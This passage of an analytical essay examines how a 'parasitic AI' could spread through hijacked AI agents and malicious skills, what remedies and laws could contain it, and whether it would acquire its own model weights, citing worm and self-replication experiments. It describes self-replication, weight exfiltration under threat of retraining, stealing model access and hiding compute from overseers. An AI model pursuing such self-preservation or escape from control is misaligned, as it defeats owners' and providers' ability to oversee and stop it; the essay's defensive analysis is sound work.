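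It is also unclear who is to blame. Censys describes OpenClaw as accepting only local connections by default, which would make owners responsible for exposing it. But Techzine, citing SecurityScorecard, reports that OpenClaw listened on all network connections unless the owner changed the setting. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to misconfigured software containers, installation on cloud servers and deliberate choices by owners. The default may have differed between versions or installation methods.

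An attacker can try to break into an agent directly through an exposed control page, but agents without one can still receive a payload through their email or the documents they read. Counts of exposed control pages are therefore better evidence of how carefully people install agents than of how many agents a parasitic AI could infect.

Malicious skills are a more direct route. In February 2026, the security company Koi reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills (about 12 percent) it had checked on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, were malicious. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a Trend Micro report from the same month about skills that installed a password stealer on Macs.

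Attempts to start something that spreads were much rarer on Moltbook, at about 0.3 percent of the posts that Papadopoulos and colleagues examined. All these figures measure opportunities or attempts, and nobody appears to have published a count of agents that attackers hijacked.

### Where the comparison with cameras fails

Agents are easier to update than cameras, but their owners still have to install the updates. Many of the devices Mirai infected had no practical way to receive a patch, whereas an OpenClaw owner can install a new version in minutes. OpenClaw's developers fixed several serious flaws on 29 January 2026, but Techzine reports that most of the installations SecurityScorecard found in the following days were running older versions.

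The owner of a hijacked agent also has more to lose than the owner of a hijacked camera. A camera that attacks a distant website costs its owner almost nothing, but an agent may have access to its owner's mail, passwords and bank account. If an infection cost the owner in the example $3,000 instead of $1,000, hardening would save them $60 on average, and they would pay the $50 for it without any outside pressure.

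This works only if owners know the risk. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) warns that students, office workers and other non-technical users often can't recognise a complex attack. An owner who believes the chance of infection is 0.5 percent would expect hardening to save only $15, even with $3,000 at stake. A parasitic AI trying to keep its hosts also has a reason to leave their owners' money alone, which would reduce the owner's loss towards the camera owner's.

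Responsibility is harder to assign for an agent than for a camera. A camera's manufacturer chose its password, wrote or bought its software and sold the finished product. An agent may combine a harness written by volunteers, a model rented from a company, a skill published by a stranger and the owner's own settings. When the agent follows instructions in a malicious email, the harness developer can blame the model, the model's developer can blame the missing sandbox, and both can blame the owner for connecting a bank account.

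### Remedies and who could apply them

| Remedy | Who could apply it | Effect in the $50 example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure defaults | Harness developers, companies that host agents | Reduces the owner's $50 towards zero |
| Disconnection | Model providers, cloud hosts, chat platforms | Prevents some of the three further infections |
| Minimum product rules | Governments | Makes sellers provide the secure defaults |
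| Liability | Legislators and courts | Makes somebody pay for the $60 of harm to others |
| Insurance | Insurers | Gives the owner a lower premium for hardening |

Secure defaults are the cheapest remedy because one developer can do the work for everybody. If 40,000 owners each spend $50 on hardening, the total is $2 million. If a developer instead spends $100,000 to make the same protection work without setup, it costs $2.50 per agent, which even the owner in the example would pay. Few owners seem to turn on OpenClaw's sandbox themselves, so leaving the choice to them has not worked well.

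Owners may turn off defaults that get in their way, so the developer could start with protections that people rarely notice, such as a control page that only the owner's computer can reach and an AGENTS.md file that the agent can't edit.

Model providers could disconnect an agent fastest, since they can recognise a known payload in its requests. The quarantine trial suggests that they shouldn't rely on emailing the owner. They could instead let the owner keep chatting with the model but refuse any request that uses tools and reply with instructions for cleaning the agent. Cloud hosts could help too. Censys found at least 30 percent of the exposed installations on Alibaba's cloud, though it warns that its scans may overstate this share.

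Agents would probably be harder to clean than Mirai's devices. AgentWorm's payload survived restarts, so few hosts would lose it by chance. Çetin and colleagues expected lower cleaning rates for malware that survives a restart. Owners who removed only part of the payload could also mistakenly tell the provider that their agent was clean. A provider should therefore check an agent's next requests for the payload before restoring full service.

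Model providers have less incentive to disconnect hijacked agents than internet providers have to disconnect infected devices. An infected camera adds nothing to an internet provider's income, but a model provider earns money from every request a rogue AI makes through a hijacked agent. If it disconnected the agent, it would lose that revenue and have to deal with customers whose work it had interrupted, sometimes by mistake. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make internet providers partly liable for infections on their networks. A similar rule for model providers would need to protect those that disconnect an agent in good faith, or they might hesitate for fear of lawsuits.

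### What product security law covers

The United Kingdom's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act could have prevented much of Mirai's spread. Since 29 April 2024, it has required makers of internet-connected consumer devices to stop using one default password for a whole product line, to publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and to state how long they will provide security updates. But it covers physical products, so it doesn't apply to a harness that someone downloads onto a laptop.

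The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers software. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers, from 11 September 2026, to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. From 11 December 2027, they must also meet its main requirements, which include secure default settings and security updates, normally for at least five years. The act applies to products that companies sell or otherwise supply commercially in the EU. It covers remote services that are part of such a product, but a model that a company offers only as an online service may fall outside it.

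The act will be harder to apply to agents than to cameras. A regulator can easily check whether two cameras have the same password, but no such test exists for resistance to prompt injection. The act also requires manufacturers to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Since nobody can yet rule out prompt injection, this requirement could ban almost every agent or none, depending on how strictly it is read. Regulators would do better to require specific protections, such as a sandbox that is on by default and credentials the model can't read.

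Some people object that such laws don't apply abroad, while Mirai's devices and victims were mostly in different countries. This is less of a problem for devices, because a manufacturer that wants to sell in Europe will often build one secure version for every market. The objection is stronger for software that anyone can download from a public repository in another country.

### Liability and insurance

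Liability makes someone pay for the harm they cause to others. Suppose the owner in the example had to compensate the other three owners whenever they could trace the infection. Hardening would then be worth its cost to the owner if the chance of tracing it was at least one half, because

$20 + 0.5 × $60 = $50

Tracing an infection through several agents to one careless owner would be difficult, and many owners couldn't pay for the damage from a large outbreak. The case for holding companies liable is stronger, since they can prevent the harm at lower cost and are easier to find.

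The EU's revised Product Liability Directive moves in this direction. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, and lets an injured person claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. But it covers only injuries, damage to private property and the loss of private data, not purely financial losses. It would therefore probably exclude most frauds and thefts of company secrets, which are among the most likely uses of hijacked agents.

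An insurer could encourage owners to harden their agents before anything goes wrong by offering a lower premium to those who use a sandbox. But infections aren't independent. If an insurer covers 10,000 agents and each has a 2 percent chance per year of a $1,000 loss, it expects to pay $200,000 a year. A single payload that infected half of them would cost it $5 million, or 25 years of expected claims. Insurers may respond by excluding large outbreaks, which is when owners would most need the cover.

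### The burden on open-source developers

The most serious objection to these rules is that they might discourage people who give their software away. The programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw as an open-source project, and it grew faster than anyone could secure it. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), researchers filed 470 security advisories against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026, about six a day. In the second half of February, they filed 150 more while the developers were still merging fixes for the first 73. A volunteer who faced fines or lawsuits for each flaw might stop publishing, which would leave users with software that nobody maintains.

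EU lawmakers accepted much of this argument. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and the liability directive has a comparable exemption. Under the Act, foundations and similar organisations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines. A company that builds a product on an open-source harness and sells it is still responsible for the whole product, including the parts it didn't write.

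This protects volunteers, but it leaves a gap where the risk may be greatest. Someone who downloads a free harness and connects it to their mail and bank account may have no manufacturer to hold responsible. Making the volunteers liable would not close the gap, because they lack the money to compensate victims and the staff to handle hundreds of reports. Model providers have both, and they earn money from every request these agents send. They could pay for security reviews of the harnesses their customers use most, and restrict tool use by agents whose harness has a known, unpatched flaw. Such restrictions would also give owners a reason to install updates, though a harness could be built or modified to misreport its version.

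## Judging whether it would acquire weights of its own

A model provider can cut off hijacked agents only while they use its models. If a parasitic AI got a model of its own, defenders would lose this remedy, which is their fastest, and would have to find the machines running the model as well as the text that carries the AI. Anyone dealing with an outbreak therefore needs to judge how close the AI is to getting its own model and whether it is likely to do so.

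The weights would almost certainly come from an open-weight model, whose developer has published them for anyone to download. A hijacked agent that runs on Claude or GPT only exchanges text with the provider, so it can't copy the model's weights. To become independent, the rogue AI would have to give the same instructions to a different model, often a weaker one.

### Four stages

| Stage | What the AI gains | What it costs | Who can still cut it off |
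|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agents | Models, tools and accounts that other people pay for | Hosts may refuse, have other work to do, or lose the payload in a clean-up | The agents' owners, model providers, platforms where the agents meet |
| Stolen access to a hosted model | A harness of its own, and no competing work | A steady supply of stolen credentials | The account's owner, the model provider |
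| Open-weight model on hijacked hardware | No provider that sees its requests, and a model it can alter | Breaking into machines with enough memory, and hiding the load | The machines' owners, cloud hosts, network operators |
| Open-weight model on paid hardware | The same, without a victim who might notice | Money, and an account in somebody's name | The cloud host, payment companies, police with a court order |

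A parasitic AI could skip stages or be at several at once. The largest change comes between the second and third stages, because until then a few companies can still see and stop everything it does.

### Stolen access to hosted models

Criminals already steal access to hosted models, a practice security companies call LLMjacking. A stolen key lets the thief use models at the victim's expense or resell the access. Business Standard explained in August 2026 that the thief may have no interest in the victim's data.

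The available figures show that this is common, but they don't establish how often it happens. According to Business Standard, methods of gaining access to models made up 16 percent of the AI-related attack techniques in a report by the security company CrowdStrike. That is a share of techniques, not a count of the accounts thieves took over. Aviatrix cites SentinelOne data from more than 11,000 customer environments, in which the number of AI-related keys and other secrets rose by about 140 percent in a year. Somebody could steal these credentials, but most of them presumably remain safe.

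Truesec describes one resale operation involving almost 33,000 internet addresses and says that a single theft can cost the victim more than $100,000 a day. All of these companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to stress the danger.

A parasitic AI would gain a lot from a stolen key. It could run a model in its own harness around the clock, without interference from an owner's instructions or tasks. It would also have a reason to spend less than an ordinary thief, since a bill of $100,000 a day gets attention. Spending $20 a day from each of 100 accounts would still buy $2,000 worth of computing a day and might pass for normal use.

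At this stage, the AI would no longer depend on the hosts' owners, but it would depend on the provider as much as before. The provider would still receive every request, including the payload, and its model's safety training would still apply.

### How much hardware a model needs

The memory that a model's weights take up is

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often store weights at 16 bits per parameter, but people who run models on small machines commonly round them to 4 bits, which makes the model slightly worse. At 4 bits, the weights of a model with 14 billion parameters take up 7 GB (14 × 4 ÷ 8), which fits on a good gaming graphics card. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 500 GB. Data-centre accelerators, the processors that run large models, often have 80 GB of memory each, so these weights would fill more than six of them,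 and the model would need more memory for its context.

| What the AI copies | Size | 80 GB accelerators | Time to copy at 100 megabits per second | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text payload | 5 KB | None | Less than a thousandth of a second | None |
| 14 billion parameters at 4 bits | 7 GB | 1, mostly empty | 9 minutes | $24–48 |
| 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 500 GB | At least 7 | 11 hours | $420–670 |

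The rents are based on cloud computing prices from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which gives $1 to $2 an hour for an older accelerator and $5 to $8 an hour for two newer ones.

The small model is 1.4 million times the size of the payload but no larger than many video games. A fraud that brought in $1,000 would pay for a machine to run the small model for three to six weeks, but would cover only about two days of running the trillion-parameter model. Size is therefore a serious obstacle only if the parasitic AI needs a model as capable as the largest ones.

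### The Toronto worm

Researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere tested the third stage in June 2026. Their worm, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, uses an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one 80 GB accelerator. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable processor, it can install the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines send their queries to that model.

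The team released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average it gained administrator rights on 23.1 of them and started copies of itself on 20.4. The paper says the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 percent. The higher figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm correctly identified.

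The worm's attempts to gain administrator rights failed 56 percent of the time, mostly because the model made mistakes in the code it wrote. The worm still got as far as it did because many copies kept trying the same machines. It also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts against three machines with flaws that became public after the model's training, because the researchers had let it look up published advisories.

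In the main runs, the researchers supplied all the model's computing from a shared pool so they could run several experiments at once. These runs therefore don't show that the worm could operate entirely on stolen hardware. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 68.8 percent of 32 attempts. The researchers had also written the tools that copied and started the worm, because the model couldn't do this reliably by itself.

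Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, calls the result a "persistent, self-sufficient virus". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), however, considers the experiment better evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, none ran defensive software, and the team deliberately gave the worm no way to conceal itself. Dividing a network into separate parts, patching, isolating infected machines and revoking credentials would still block the worm's routes.

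These doubts about how far the worm would spread in a defended network don't affect its independence from model providers, which could neither see nor refuse its requests.

### Copying a model to another machine

The Toronto worm was built to attack networks. Two other groups asked whether ordinary models can copy a whole AI system, including its weights, when told to.

In earlier work at Fudan University in Shanghai, Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 AI systems, and 11 of them started a working copy on another device (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). Some used models with only 14 billion parameters. But according to Fudan's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, each system got access to the target device by logging in through a service that the researchers ran on their own network, so it didn't have to break in. The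 researchers had also designed the harness to get as much as possible out of each model.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a test in which the agent also had to break into the target machine. Their prompt named the target and told the agent to get into it, find login details and install a copy of a model. The target ran a web application with one easily exploited flaw and no defences. The application held the login details for the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. The target also had processors powerful enough to run the model.

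| Model that did the work | Model it installed | Success, excluding refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 81% | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 33% | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 16 of 59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% | 9 of 124 |

The first two rows matter most for a parasitic AI, because they correspond to a hijacked agent that runs on a hosted model and installs an open-weight one. Models improved quickly at this. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 6 percent of runs.

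Copies could also make further copies. In a demonstration consisting of one prepared run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single prompt. In the laboratory, the success rate of the larger Qwen model fell to 9 percent at the second hop and 6 percent at the third, on different targets. At 6 percent, each copy would need to attack more than 16 suitable machines to produce more than one new copy on average.

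Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, since few servers on the internet have the right processors and even fewer are easy to break into. Their public simulator projects how agents would spread if they were as successful in the real world as in the laboratory, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that they regard its results as an upper limit. Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, argues that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos couldn't feasibly copy itself because of the resources it needs. He is more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks.

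His first point is sound but doesn't rule out moving to a smaller model. The Qwen weights took up about 119 GB, and the agents usually moved them and got them running within an hour.

### Fifteen television boxes

If powerful machines are scarce, a parasitic AI might combine weak ones. Anthropic reported experiments with this on 12 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the necessary steps but struggled to complete all of them in sequence. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests. Anthropic estimated that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

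The most detailed account of the experiments is in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile commentary on a partisan site, so its details may be unreliable. It reports that the researchers linked 15 cheap television boxes and ran a model across them at 0.39 tokens a second. A token is about three-quarters of a word. At that speed, an agent that writes 500 tokens per step would take about 21 minutes for each one and could write about 34,000 tokens a day.

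In the replication test, GLM-5.2 reached all eight target devices in four of five trials, but the researchers had left the devices open. GLM-5.2 was too large to run on them, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. The small models' performance in the other tests suggests that the installed ones would have had trouble continuing alone.

Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post, as Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but warned against treating it as a prediction. Anthropic did not show that a model could spread through commercial data centres, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models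 Could Soon Self-Replicate* (2026).

A network of television boxes would be a poor replacement for hijacked agents, but a parasitic AI could still use one to keep a copy of its instructions and slowly look for new hosts.

### Reasons to stay and reasons to leave

A parasitic AI that stays dependent on its hosts uses strong models for free. It is also easier to hide, because a paragraph in a persistent file takes up no noticeable space or power, whereas a model that runs day and night keeps a processor busy and may slow down the owner's programs. And text spreads more easily than a model, which needs a powerful, reachable and badly protected machine.

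The rogue AI would have reason to leave because all of these advantages depend on other people. The supply of hosts could shrink as developers release more resistant models, and even infected hosts may refuse to do serious harm. An open-weight model can also refuse, as Qwen often did in Palisade's tests, but Air and colleagues note that anyone who has the weights can remove the safety training by training the model further. If most hosts use one provider, that provider could stop most of the network within hours.

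The reasons to leave get stronger as defenders get better, but by then the AI has fewer hosts to help it leave. It would do best to prepare while it still has many. Suppose it has 1,000 hosts, and 2 percent of them can reach a machine that could run a model. If each of those 20 makes one attempt with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If each attempt also has a 10 percent chance of alerting somebody, the chance of at least one alert is 88 percent too. Under these made-up assumptions, a large parasitic AI that tried to get weights would probably succeed, but it would probably also alert somebody. The outcome would then depend on whether whoever got the alert recognised it as part of a larger operation.

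A parasitic AI that nobody is fighting has little to gain from the risk of acquiring its own weights. It is more likely to start by stealing access to hosted models, which takes fewer steps and lets it keep using the better model.

### Keeping both

A parasitic AI could run a small model of its own on one or two machines as a remote controller, the third of the arrangements described earlier, and still leave the demanding work to hijacked agents with stronger models. The Toronto worm divides its work in a similar way, since a few machines with good processors do the reasoning for many that lack them.

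A small model of its own would make the network much harder to shut down. If providers blocked every host, the small model would still have its notes and could reword the payload for a new attempt. If defenders found the small model first, the hosts could install another. Defenders would have to remove both at about the same time, as Operation Tovar did with the layers of Gameover Zeus.

The AI might not need to store the weights. In some of Palisade's runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent noticed that the model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine, although nobody had suggested this. A few kilobytes of text could be enough to restore an independent copy, as long as one host had suitable hardware and the model was still online. Removing one public copy wouldn't help much, because popular open-weight models are available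 from many places.

### Whether a text would seek independence

All this assumes that something in the parasitic AI is trying to survive. A sceptic would object that a payload is only text and that its goal can disappear within a few hops, as happened with the American dominance payload in the mind-virus study. Obtaining weights takes many steps, so the AI would need a goal that lasts longer than that.

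The evidence mostly supports the sceptic's view of current models. In the Toronto and Palisade experiments, researchers told the agents to spread. Air and colleagues conclude that current systems may have no persistent motivation to replicate. They cite the UK AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts even as models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

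Under special conditions, however, some models have tried to copy themselves. Researchers at Fudan University describe a run in which a system learned of a plan to shut it down and began to copy itself without being told to, but they don't report how often this happened. Air and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment with Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, the model tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent otherwise.

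The objection is weaker if agents don't have to restate the goal as they pass it on. A person who writes a payload can include an order to obtain weights and have ordinary software copy it exactly, or send the order later through a command channel. That person could also avoid the transition by supplying a model from the start, as the Toronto researchers did.

Clean-ups could also favour independent copies even if no copy was pursuing independence. Suppose 10,000 hosts carry slightly different versions of a payload, and ten of those versions happen to have led their hosts to install a local model. If providers then stop 99.9 percent of the ordinary hosts but can't reach the ten, about ten of each kind remain. The independent share has risen from one in a thousand to one in two. Versions that install a local model would first have to arise, and nobody has reported one. Still, the survivors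 of a clean-up may differ from the hosts that defenders studied before it.

### Signs of a move

| Sign | Who would see it |
|---|---|
| Hijacked agents check what processors a machine has, or look for models to download | Model providers, in the agents' requests; owners, in the agents' logs |
| Agents collect keys for AI services, or somebody tests many such keys in a short time | Model providers, owners of the accounts |
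| An account's use of a model rises, or continues while its owner is away | The account's owner, the model provider |
| A machine that never ran models downloads several gigabytes of weights or receives them from another machine | Network operators, sites that host models |
| A new program that runs a model appears, and the processor is busy at odd hours | The machine's owner, the cloud host |
| Many weak devices send regular requests to one powerful machine | Network operators |
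| New customers rent accelerators with stolen cards or through hijacked agents | Cloud hosts, payment companies |
| Providers have blocked the known hosts, but new copies of the payload keep appearing | Investigators who combine reports from several providers |

The first two signs are the most valuable because they appear while a provider can still act. A provider that finds a payload in its customers' requests should search them for any interest in hardware, weights or keys before blocking them, and should warn the cloud hosts involved.

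Later signs are harder to interpret. Air and colleagues note that large transfers of weights and new model servers are routine at companies that work with AI, and that their agents used several methods of transfer and set up each copy differently. The context of a transfer is more informative than its size. A 119 GB transfer is weak evidence of a rogue AI copying weights at an AI laboratory but much stronger evidence at a dentist's office, especially if an AI agent started it.

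Speed is a further difficulty. Each copy in the Palisade experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If the number of copies doubled every day, one copy would become about a thousand in ten days. If it doubled every three days, which is closer to the "doubling time of days" that Freedom Bunker quotes from Anthropic, there would be about ten.

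The hardest case to detect is probably a small model running on a home computer. No cloud host or company security team monitors that machine, a 7 GB download looks like a game update to the internet provider, and the owner may notice only a louder fan.
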